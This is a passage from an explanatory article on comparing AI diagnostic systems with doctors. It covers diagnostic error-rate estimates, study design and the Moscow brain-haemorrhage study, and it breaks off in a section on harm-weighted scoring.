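# Can AI diagnostic systems be judged safer than doctors? Error rates, fair comparison and the physical examination

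## What does "safer than a doctor" mean?

Medical diagnosis is the process of finding out which health problem explains a patient's symptoms, or the conclusion reached. An AI diagnostic system is software that does part of this work, such as marking a suspicious spot on a breast X-ray or reading a written account of an illness and listing the diseases that could cause it. In many recent tests, such software has scored higher than doctors given the same cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these results.

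Comparisons of AI diagnostic systems with doctors usually reach the public as two percentages, one for the machine and one for the doctors. To judge which is safer, readers also need to know how much of the diagnostic work the test covered, which doctors took it, how the researchers decided which answers were correct, and how much a wrong answer would have harmed a patient.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

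The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a provisional diagnosis and gather more information until they know enough to act.

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 82 is confused and has stopped eating, so her daughter brings her to a clinic. The doctor first takes the history, which covers the current illness, past diseases, medicines and life at home. Most of it has to come from the daughter. Then the doctor examines the woman, watching how she breathes and holds herself, listening to her chest and pressing on her abdomen. By now the doctor has a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the illness. It includes pneumonia, although she has no cough or fever, and a urinary infection, because, as the committee notes, infections in older people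 often appear as lethargy, poor appetite or muddled thinking. It also includes a heart attack, which at her age may cause tiredness and confusion without chest pain.

The list guides the choice of tests: a chest X-ray, a urine test, a heart tracing and blood tests. Primary care clinicians report uncertainty about which laboratory test to order in roughly 15 percent of diagnostic encounters, according to research cited by the National Academies. The laboratory analysis is the part of testing least prone to error. Errors are more common earlier, when someone chooses the test or handles the sample, or later, when someone reads the result and acts on it.

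The doctor interprets a test result alongside everything else known about the patient. A faint shadow on the X-ray counts for more if the doctor has also heard crackles at the base of one lung. The doctor then decides, usually without certainty. The physician Jerome Kassirer, whom the committee quotes, argued that no number of tests can make a diagnosis certain, and that the doctor's task is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment well.

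How far doctors should pursue a diagnosis depends on the stakes. A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can kill quickly, so doctors test for it even when they only slightly suspect it. The committee also recounts a 1983 analysis of a 90-year-old practising lawyer with a new 1.5-centimetre lump in one lung. Cancer was likely and a biopsy was dangerous, and the radiation specialists were comfortable treating without one. That may well have been the best decision available, but without a biopsy nobody could have checked whether the diagnosis was right.

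The last step is to keep revising the diagnosis. If the woman takes antibiotics and is no better after a few days, the doctor returns to the list. Even her response to treatment is unreliable evidence, because some people with the right diagnosis don't respond to treatment and others recover on their own with the wrong one. Illnesses that look identical on the day they begin also become easier to tell apart over time.

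### Which steps software performs

Most of the AI that regulators have authorized works on one step of diagnosis, interpreting a test, and on one kind of test, radiology images. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorizations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list, with decisions up to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 76.2 percent. The rest includes software that analyses heart tracings or lung sounds, or spots polyps during a colonoscopy. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI inside, and some of that AI only cleans up the image. The total counts permissions to sell, with separate entries for successive versions of a product, and doesn't measure how often anyone uses the devices or how patients fare.

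An image reader of this kind answers a narrow question, such as whether a retina shows damage from diabetes. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and reason about a written case, so it can cover more of the loop. It can propose a differential diagnosis, suggest the next test and draft a treatment plan, which are among the tasks Brodeur and colleagues set. It can also question a patient by chat, and many models now accept images. But it depends on a person or a device for physical findings, and Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested text alone, without the sights and sounds that clinicians routinely use.

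American regulators draw a line in roughly the same place. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes FDA guidance from 2026. Under it, software that supports clinical decisions can stay outside the rules for medical devices only if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images. A text-based assistant for doctors may therefore reach a hospital without the review required for software that reads mammograms. Some authorized devices now contain LLMs too, though not necessarily for diagnosis. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes a diabetes app that its maker, UpDoc, bills as the first FDA-cleared software with an LLM that patients talk to. The LLM handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan from the patient's doctor.

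For more than sixty years, researchers have tested diagnostic programs on vignettes, which are written case descriptions that stand in for real patients. The practice goes back to Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), a paper in *Science* on how logic, probability and value theory (the weighing of good and bad outcomes) help explain how physicians reason. Brodeur and colleagues credit Ledley and Lusted with making difficult vignettes the standard test.

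Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, and doctors and software can be tested on the same ones. But someone has already taken the history, examined the patient, and chosen which findings to include. Such tidy cases may make the software look better than it would on messier records, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four comparisons behind one headline

"AI safer than doctors" could be the headline for at least four kinds of study. They differ in the comparator, which is what the researchers measure the AI against.

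In a test of AI alone, researchers give the same cases to the software and to doctors and mark both sets of answers, with no clinician changing the software's output. This is a fair measure of what the software can do with those cases, but a poor guide to what happens when a doctor uses it. Measuring that requires a separate comparison between doctors with AI and doctors without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes a trial that made both comparisons. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, had a median score of 76 percent, while those with conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 percent. Both "AI beats doctors" and "AI fails to help doctors" would have been accurate headlines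 for this trial.

The result also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. Goh's volunteers worked in internal, family and emergency medicine. On a case of rare blood disease, a specialist in blood disorders might have done better than they did, and two specialists conferring might have done better still. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, compared AI-supported reading with the national programme's standard double reading, in which two radiologists look at each mammogram. Among nearly 106,000 women, reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and double reading found 5.0. That is a strong result against a demanding standard, but radiologists worked in both groups, so the trial cannot show how the software would have done without them.

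Sometimes the alternative to the software is no care. For a person with diabetes who would wait a year for an eye examination, or never get one, imperfect software that reads retinal images at the local clinic may be the best option available. Sánchez cites a trial of software that screens for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye) and gives its result without a specialist checking the images. In 900 people with diabetes, it met accuracy targets fixed in advance. To show that the software is better than no care, researchers would have to follow people with and without access to it and count how many in each group kept their sight. They would also have to count those who skipped a proper examination because the software had found no retinopathy.

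### Counting right and wrong answers

Scoring a diagnosis as right or wrong requires a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines this as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. It can be a biopsy, later follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. Even the best available method can be wrong, and if a panel misdiagnoses a patient, the study will count a correct diagnosis by the software as an error.

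The retinopathy trial supplies realistic figures for the other basic terms. Its software had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent, which is the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identified. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7 percent. Suppose a clinic used it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 had retinopathy. The prevalence, or share of the people tested who have the disease, would be 10 percent, and with the trial's rates the clinic could expect these counts:

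| | Has retinopathy | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Software negative | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Someone who has just had a positive result will care most about the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Here it is 87 out of 171, about half. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same software would produce about 9 correct alarms and 92 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 9 percent. A single figure for overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The software in the table classifies 903 of the 1,000 people correctly, but calling everyone healthy would be correct for 900 of them.

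Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, its positive predictive value was 12 percent, meaning nearly nine in ten alerts were false alarms, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time, so they were in no position to notice these error rates.

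Sensitivity and specificity can also vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so Bossuyt and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed properties of a test. A study that takes only healthy volunteers as its disease-free group may report figures that clinics will not reproduce. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) now provides an extended checklist for AI studies.

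### Accuracy and harm

A diagnostic error usually means a missed, wrong or late diagnosis when the available information should have allowed a better one, but researchers disagree about the details. A National Academies committee found so many competing definitions that it wrote its own, which defines an error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Because this definition depends on what the patient receives, it can include cases where a careful doctor was misled by an unusual presentation. Hardeep Singh, a researcher on diagnostic safety, counts only missed opportunities, where somebody could have done something different at the time. Vignette tests fit neither definition well because, although their answers can be marked, they usually involve no delay to measure and no patient to inform.

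An error under any of these definitions does not necessarily hurt the patient, and a patient can be hurt even when the final diagnosis is correct. Suppose three people have chest pain. The first has a strained muscle, which the doctor misdiagnoses as acid reflux, but the pain fades within a week and nothing else happens. The second is having a heart attack. The doctor diagnoses reflux again and sends the patient home, where heart muscle dies that prompt treatment would have saved. The third does have reflux and is eventually diagnosed correctly, but only after an unnecessary cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries, has caused a serious bleed. An accuracy score would count only the third case as a success, although the first patient was the only one who came to no harm.

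Accuracy is about whether a diagnosis was right, while safety is about whether a miss, a delay or a needless test or treatment injured someone. Whether a mistake injures someone depends partly on who else is around to catch it. A National Academies committee gives the example of a radiologist who reports a chest X-ray as clear. The patient's primary care clinician then looks at the image and sees something that needs following up. The patient gets the right diagnosis, and the committee classes the episode as a near miss, although a reading test would count the radiologist's report as an error. Software with the same error rate would leave that patient undiagnosed in a place where nobody looks at the image again.

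A correct diagnosis can still harm the patient. Overdiagnosis is the accurate detection of a disease that would never have troubled the patient, as happens with some slow-growing cancers of the breast, prostate and thyroid. Doctors generally can't tell which patients these are, so they treat them, with the usual side effects. Each of these diagnoses still counts as correct on an accuracy test. Some of the extra cancers found in the MASAI trial may be overdiagnosed, or they may be cancers that earlier treatment will cure. The trial's three analyses can't show which because, as Sánchez points out, none of them measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

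## How often do doctors get a diagnosis wrong?

Hospitals and clinics seldom count their own diagnostic errors, so the published figures are estimates. They depend heavily on which mistakes researchers count and in which patients. The neurologist David Newman-Toker (2025) gives the extremes in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* The rate may be less than 0.1 percent if researchers count only preventable deaths across all visits to any kind of clinician, but close to 100 percent if they count every delay, however short, in people whose disease is hard to recognise.

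### Twelve million outpatients

In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) estimated that 5.08 percent of US adults, or about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. This widely quoted figure combines three of their own earlier studies, and nearly all of it comes from the one in primary care.

That study covered more than 200,000 visits by 81,483 patients to two large health systems in 2006 and 2007. There were too many records to read, so a computer search picked out visits followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or an unscheduled return. Reviewers then read samples of these records and of those from the remaining visits. They counted only missed opportunities for diagnosis, such as when a doctor noted an abnormal finding but did not pursue it.

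| Within 14 days of the visit | Visits | Records read | Errors found | Errors estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 227 |
| Unscheduled return | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 4,104 |

The estimated errors add up to 5,126, or 6.29 percent of the number of patients. About four in five American adults seek outpatient care in a given year, so the rate among all adults is 5.06 percent. Adding estimates of missed bowel and lung cancers from the other two studies raises it to 5.08 percent.

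The 5 percent is therefore a rate per adult per year. The rate per visit, from the same data, is about 2.4 percent. Four-fifths of the estimated errors come from the table's last row, where reviewers found only 13 errors, each of which counts as about 316 in the total. If the reviewers had not judged five of those 13 to be errors, the national figure would have been about 3.5 percent.

Singh and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher than 5 percent, because records are incomplete and their search was poor at catching uncommon or slow-moving diseases. They also estimate that about half of the errors could have caused severe harm. Far fewer patients seem to be severely harmed. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, cites an estimate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year,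 roughly 60 percent of them caused by diagnostic error. That is about 21 cases per 100,000 patients, compared with about 6,300 errors of any kind per 100,000 patients in the American data.

### 795,000 deaths and disabilities

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many people die or become permanently disabled each year after clinicians miss a dangerous disease or find it late. Its analysis starts with diseases instead of visits.

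The researchers chose 15 diseases: five vascular events such as stroke, five infections such as sepsis, and five cancers. For each disease, they multiplied the number of new US cases by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. For example, about 952,000 Americans had a stroke each year. Earlier studies suggested that clinicians initially miss 17.5 percent of strokes, or 166,000 cases, and the researchers estimated that 94,000 of those patients died or became permanently disabled.

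The study's 15 diseases account for only 403,000 of the serious harms. The team added 200,000 for all other vascular events, infections and cancers, assuming that clinicians miss these as often as the named diseases in the same group. They then divided the sum by 0.758, because earlier clinical studies had traced 75.8 percent of serious harms to these three groups. This gives a total of 795,000 serious harms, including 371,000 deaths, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. A more cautious count of how many people have the diseases lowers the total to 549,000.

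The error rates rest on a solid base of 47 studies covering nearly 943,000 patients. The evidence for the harm rates is weaker. They come from five studies with a total of 1,216 errors, and the team adjusted them for each disease using severity weights from malpractice claims. The total also includes some people whom a prompt diagnosis would not have saved, because it counts anyone who suffered serious harm from a disease after clinicians missed it. Newman-Toker and colleagues say that the preventable share is uncertain. Their estimate of 371,000 deaths would be 14.1 percent of all US deaths in 2014, compared with the 8.4 percent of deaths attributed to misdiagnosis in hospital autopsy studies.

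A patient's risk depends on what is wrong. On these estimates, someone who visits a doctor for any reason has less than a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis. For someone who already has a dangerous disease, there is about an 11 percent chance that clinicians will miss it at first, and about a 4 percent chance that they will miss it and the patient will then die or become disabled. Miss rates also vary widely by disease. Clinicians miss about 1.5 percent of heart attacks but 62 percent of spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection near the spinal cord. Newman-Toker links the low rate for heart attacks to better tests, standard procedures for chest pain, and payment and regulatory incentives. He also notes that clinicians miss strokes about 14 times as often when the patient is dizzy as when the patient has muscle weakness.

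### Patients in hospital

Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, read the records of 347 people on the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15 percent), and 43 of those 52 (83 percent) came to harm. Most of the harm was moderate, such as a longer stay or an invasive procedure, but five patients died, became permanently disabled or had a life-threatening crisis.

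*Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, by Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, used similar methods at a Boston hospital and found a rate of 7.2 percent. Marx and colleagues compare this with their own 15 percent, but the Boston study counted only errors that did harm. The matching Swiss figure is 43 out of 347, or 12 percent. The rates for severe harm are much closer, at 1.4 percent in Switzerland and 1.1 percent in Boston, although the Swiss rate is based on only five patients. Newman-Toker offers a reason to expect closer agreement on severe harm. Researchers can disagree about how long a delay must be before it counts as an error, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a patient died.

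Part of the remaining gap comes from which patients were reviewed. In the Swiss study, people with dementia, delirium or mental illness had about twice the odds of an error, and they made up 42 percent of the patients reviewed but only 35 percent of those eligible. Rates also varied widely between patient groups in the Boston data, where Dalal and colleagues found harmful errors in 28.5 percent of patients who had moved to intensive care, 12.8 percent of those who died within 90 days, 7.7 percent of those with other complications and 5.7 percent of those with none of these events. They weighted each group by its actual size to get an overall rate of 7.2 percent.

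Many American researchers have studied only high-risk groups. Raffel, Kantor and colleagues (2020) studied patients readmitted within a week of going home. Healio's *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a study by Auerbach and colleagues of patients who died or went to intensive care. Marx and colleagues report error rates from 6 to 23 percent across studies of this kind. These figures are useful to a hospital looking for its worst failures, but they don't apply to the average inpatient.

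Error rates also depend on how a study defines an error. The Swiss reviewers counted a missed opportunity even when nobody established what the patient had, which they suggest is one reason for their higher rate. In cancer research, according to Newman-Toker, studies that count short delays can find errors in more than half of patients, while studies that count only long ones find them in fewer than 10 percent. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, another Swiss study, avoids the word "error" for this reason and measures how often the emergency department's diagnosis differs from the one at discharge.

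### Reading a record when the ending is known

Even reviewers who use the same definition and read the same record often disagree. On the kappa statistic, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.43 in Switzerland and 0.52 in Boston. Both Swiss reviewers independently saw an error in only 18 patients. Most of the other errors came from cases where they first disagreed, then reached a verdict in discussion with senior colleagues. Counting only the 18 would have given an error rate of 5 percent instead of 15 percent.

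Reviewers also usually know what happened next, which can make the outcome seem more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias. One of the Swiss patients arrived with a fever, a racing heart and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. They also worried about a clot in the lungs but could not rule it out, because the patient's iodine allergy prevented the usual scan. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected the clot. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. To a reader who knows this, the blisters look like a clear warning, but that night the doctors had another explanation that also fitted. Marx and colleagues had their reviewers read each record in chronological order to limit the bias,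 but still list it among the study's weaknesses.

### The dispute over emergency departments

*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (2022), a review by Johns Hopkins researchers for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), drew a much angrier response than any of these studies. It estimated that 7.4 million of the 130 million US emergency visits each year, or 5.7 percent, involve a diagnostic error. It also estimated that these errors cause 371,000 serious harms a year, with a plausible range of 142,000 to 909,000.

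Emergency medicine organisations protested against the report in a letter dated the day before it came out. They called its conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous", as quoted by Springston in *Several Groups Deeply Concerned About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) objected in particular to the claim of 250,000 deaths a year, and grouped the report with other sensational estimates of deaths from medical error.

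The most substantial objection is that the review extrapolated its overall estimates from four small studies, all outside the United States. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a study of US Medicare claims, makes this point. Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, who wrote the review, replied that two other good studies had found similar death rates, of 0.2 to 0.3 percent. On their figures, misdiagnosis would account for 6.7 percent of deaths linked to emergency care, which is within the range that autopsy studies report. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* includes this reply and the response of one critic, Panthagani, who said she had already addressed those studies and stood by her criticism. Newman-Toker's team issued corrections and an addendum in August 2023.

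Four small foreign studies are weak evidence for a national total, as the wide range of 142,000 to 909,000 serious harms suggests. The review's error rates for particular diseases are less open to this objection because they draw on many more studies. This matters for the 795,000 estimate, which takes its rates for stroke, heart attack, sepsis, aortic disease and clots in the veins from the review.

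In his later editorial, Newman-Toker notes that error rates are similar across settings, at 7.2 percent for inpatients, 5.2 percent in emergency departments and 6.3 percent in primary care. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the rates are counted differently. The inpatient figure covers harmful errors per hospital case. The primary care figure appears to be the 6.29 percent that Singh and colleagues calculated per patient per year, but Newman-Toker uses it as a rate per visit when he estimates that Americans experience about 75 million diagnostic errors annually. The same data give a per-visit rate less than half as high.

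### What goes wrong

The most common failure in the Swiss study was that doctors did not think of the right diagnosis, or thought of it too late. This contributed to the error in 40 of the 52 patients. In 31, doctors failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late, and in 30 they failed to follow up an important finding from the physical examination or did so late. The numbers overlap because Marx and colleagues identified an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error.

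One of their cases shows how the failures build on each other. A patient with a history of extensive blood clots came in with bleeding and a narrowed bowel, and the doctors stopped the patient's blood thinner. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain when breathing in and a drop in blood oxygen. As the patient got worse, with a fever and a racing heart, the team suspected pneumonia. The chest X-ray didn't show it, and they decided to watch and wait. They ordered the scan that revealed clots in both lungs only after the patient fainted. They had known about the earlier clots and the stopped blood thinner, but were too late in connecting them to the new symptoms.

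Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biased reasoning does, according to the research Sánchez reviews, and training doctors to notice their biases has had inconsistent results.

### Errors that nobody finds

Hindsight may inflate the error count in some records, but many errors are never recorded. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another doctor, without the first doctor learning of the error. *Framing diagnostic error* notes that when several clinicians agree on the wrong answer, their agreement can hide the mistake until someone looks back or the patient complains. The doctor who made the error often wrote the record. If that doctor never asked about a symptom, a reviewer may be unable to tell that the patient had it.

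Some researchers have tested how much medical records leave out by sending actors with scripted illnesses to general medicine clinics. Newman-Toker reports that only 5 percent of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments were apparent from the doctors' notes. He also describes two studies by one research group at the same two hospitals. One reviewed selected records, while the other followed emergency patients forward in time and telephoned them afterwards. The follow-up study found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as the record review, and 27 times as many deaths attributable to misdiagnosis.

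Mild conditions are especially easy to overlook. In one trial that tested patients directly, more than 90 percent of those with the most common inner-ear cause of vertigo had received a wrong diagnosis. Newman-Toker estimates that this condition alone could add five million errors a year in the United States, few of which chart reviews would catch. Reviewers can also miss serious errors if they aren't looking for them. According to Auerbach and colleagues, quoted by Healio, one general review of harm in hospitals identified a diagnostic error in only 10 of nearly 1,000 harmful events.

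Most of the studies also ignore cases where doctors diagnose and treat a disease the patient doesn't have. For these reasons, Newman-Toker takes seriously the older expert guess that 10 to 15 percent of diagnoses are wrong, though nobody has measured that rate directly.

### Ordinary patients and puzzle cases

Doctors do far worse on the difficult cases that medical journals publish as puzzles than they appear to do in clinics. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), who both work for a medical AI company, describe such cases in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* as more complex than ordinary vignettes, with red herrings that make them challenging for physicians. A 64 percent failure rate on a set of these puzzles and a 5 percent error rate in practice can come from equally competent doctors, or even the same ones.

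Suppose a group of doctors sees 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have cases as hard as the diagnostic puzzles that journals publish. The doctors misdiagnose 64 percent of those 30, or about 19 patients. They also misdiagnose 31 of the other 970, or about 3 percent. That makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, or 5 percent. If a journal published only the 30 hard cases and tested equally good doctors on them, those doctors could be expected to get 64 percent wrong.

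The scoring also differs. A wrong answer to a journal puzzle counts as a failure however reasonable it was. Singh and colleagues excluded unusual presentations and sensible decisions to wait and see, so many patients who would make good puzzles could not have added to their 5 percent. An unsure doctor in a clinic can also order another test, ring a colleague or ask the patient to come back, and no error is counted if the second visit settles the diagnosis in time.

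## How should two diagnostic error rates be compared?

An error rate depends on the patients as well as on whoever diagnoses them. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a brain scan shows bleeding, a formula gives the exact relation:

error rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first half counts misses, and the second half counts false alarms. If two error rates come from groups with different prevalence, part of the gap between them may come from that difference rather than from diagnostic skill.

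### A low error rate can be worthless

Suppose 1 percent of the people tested for a disease have it. A program that calls everyone healthy has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent, so its error rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 1 percent. A doctor with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent has an error rate of 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5 percent.

The program's error rate is about a fifth of the doctor's. But if 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them are ill, the program finds none of the ill people, while the doctor finds 90 and raises 495 false alarms. Almost any patient would prefer the doctor if an alarm leads to a blood test. The choice is harder if an alarm leads straight to major surgery, because only 90 of the doctor's 585 alarms are correct.

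The error rate combines misses and false alarms, which are different kinds of error, so readers need a separate count of each. Studies often don't report these counts. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that classifies recordings of children's breathing, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct the basic table of right and wrong results.

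### Brain haemorrhage on emergency CT

A large study from Moscow does give the counts. For *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) drew 3,409 brain scans at random from the 439,542 that three commercial AI programs had processed in 67 hospitals between 2022 and 2024. Two expert radiologists found bleeding inside the skull in 1,101 (32.3 percent). Taken together, the programs had a sensitivity of 95.91 percent and a specificity of 87.35 percent, compared with 98.91 percent and 99.83 percent for the radiologists who had reported the scans in their normal work.

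At a hospital that orders brain scans more freely, perhaps only 5 percent would show bleeding. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same there, 1,000 scans would give these results:

| Per 1,000 scans, 50 of them with bleeding | AI alone | Radiologists able to see the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Bleeds missed | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 120.2 | 1.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 28.5% | 96.8% |
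| Error rate | 12.2% | 0.2% |

In the Moscow sample, 78 percent of the AI's alarms were correct. At 5 percent prevalence, fewer than three in ten would be. The AI's error rate would rise from 9.9 to 12.2 percent, because most of its errors are false alarms and more of the people tested would be healthy. The radiologists' error rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, because most of their errors were misses.

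The radiologists could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, though they didn't have to use it. The study therefore compares AI alone with radiologists who had AI available, and it can't show how well the radiologists would have done without it. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite other research in which radiologists were about equally accurate with AI (99.2 percent) and without it (99.5 percent), so the software may not explain much of the radiologists' lead over AI alone. The radiologists in the Moscow study missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had flagged.

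The AI column also pools results from three programs, so its figures don't describe any single product a hospital could buy. Specificity was 75.4 percent for one program and above 91 percent for the other two.

### The same patients, the same information

The Moscow study had a paired design, meaning that both sides read the same scans. Neither side could get an easier set of patients, and the researchers could see which scans each side got wrong. Of the 1,101 scans with bleeding, both sides got 1,044 right, so the comparison of sensitivity rests on the other 57. The AI missed 45 bleeds that the radiologists found, and the radiologists missed 12 that the AI found. With McNemar's test, researchers can work out how likely such an uneven split would be if the two sides were equally good. It uses only those two counts, b and c:

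χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|45 − 12| − 1)² / 57 = 17.96

A value this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Comparing the sensitivities of software and doctors doesn't show whether they miss the same cases. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of software that detects 95 percent of the nodules on chest scans when radiologists detect 90 percent. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software misses 50 and the radiologists miss 100. If the radiologists also miss all 50 that the software misses, they add nothing to what it finds. If they miss none of the same nodules, the two together find all 1,000. Langlotz expects radiologists to catch some of the nodules the software misses, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with the software would miss those nodules.

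When a paired design is impractical, researchers can randomly assign patients to one of the two diagnostic methods. QUADAS-C is a tool for judging bias in studies that compare two tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, it includes questions about pairing or random allocation, and about whether the readers of one test knew the other's results. As a comparison of AI with unaided radiologists, the Moscow study is strong on pairing but weak on blinding.

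Differences in information can be easy to miss. A radiologist who knows that the patient fell downstairs this morning, and who has last year's scan for comparison, has more information than software that receives only today's images. Researchers should give both sides the same material if they want to learn which reads images better, but let each have whatever it would have in practice if they want to learn which service would be safer. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the side that does better in one may not do better in the other.

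The reference standard also has to be fair to both sides. The Moscow experts could see the radiologist's report and the AI's output while they decided whether a scan showed bleeding. The AI and the radiologist gave the same answer on 3,055 scans, and the published counts imply that the experts never overruled a shared answer. Perhaps the AI and the radiologists had no errors in common, or perhaps the experts looked less hard for a different answer when they saw two that matched. This uncertainty weakens the study's most hopeful finding, that AI and radiologists never missed the same bleed. That finding also rests on only 12 misses by radiologists, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that AI would also miss runs from 0 to 26.5 percent.

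Khoruzhaya and colleagues also left out scans the experts could not agree on and scans the software failed to process properly. A hospital using the software would still have to deal with both.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A missed brain haemorrhage can kill, while a false alarm may cost a radiologist only a few minutes. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit that puts the two on one scale:

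net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the weight of one false alarm relative to one correctly identified patient. It comes from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. In their example, a doctor is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, so the threshold is 10 percent. The odds at 10 percent are 1 to 9, so w is 1/9, and the doctor in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that at a threshold of 5 percent, a miss is 19 times as bad.

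At a threshold of 5 percent, the doctor with the 5 percent error rate has a net benefit of 0.009 − 0.0495/19, or 0.0064. That is as good as finding 64 ill people in every 10,000 with no false alarms. The program that calls everyone healthy has a net benefit of zero. A shortcut from Hoessly (2026), *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, is that acting on a test is better than treating no one if the test's positive predictive value is higher than the threshold. The doctor's positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or 15.4 percent, so the doctor does better than the program whenever a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

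In the Moscow study, the radiologists had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the programs, so they did better however the two errors are weighted. The weight matters when each option is better on one kind of error. One of the three programs had a sensitivity of 97.4 percent and a specificity of 75.4 percent, while another had 93.2 and 92.3 percent. At 5 percent prevalence, the first would find about two more bleeds per 1,000 scans but raise about 160 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if a missed bleed were more than roughly 75 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison is only an illustration, because the programs read different scans and the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

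People will disagree about the weight, so Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold that doctors and patients could reasonably hold.

Net benefit still treats all misses as equally bad. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded each error by how much harm it could do. They used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible tests, treatments and other actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could do severe harm, and 9 meant that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

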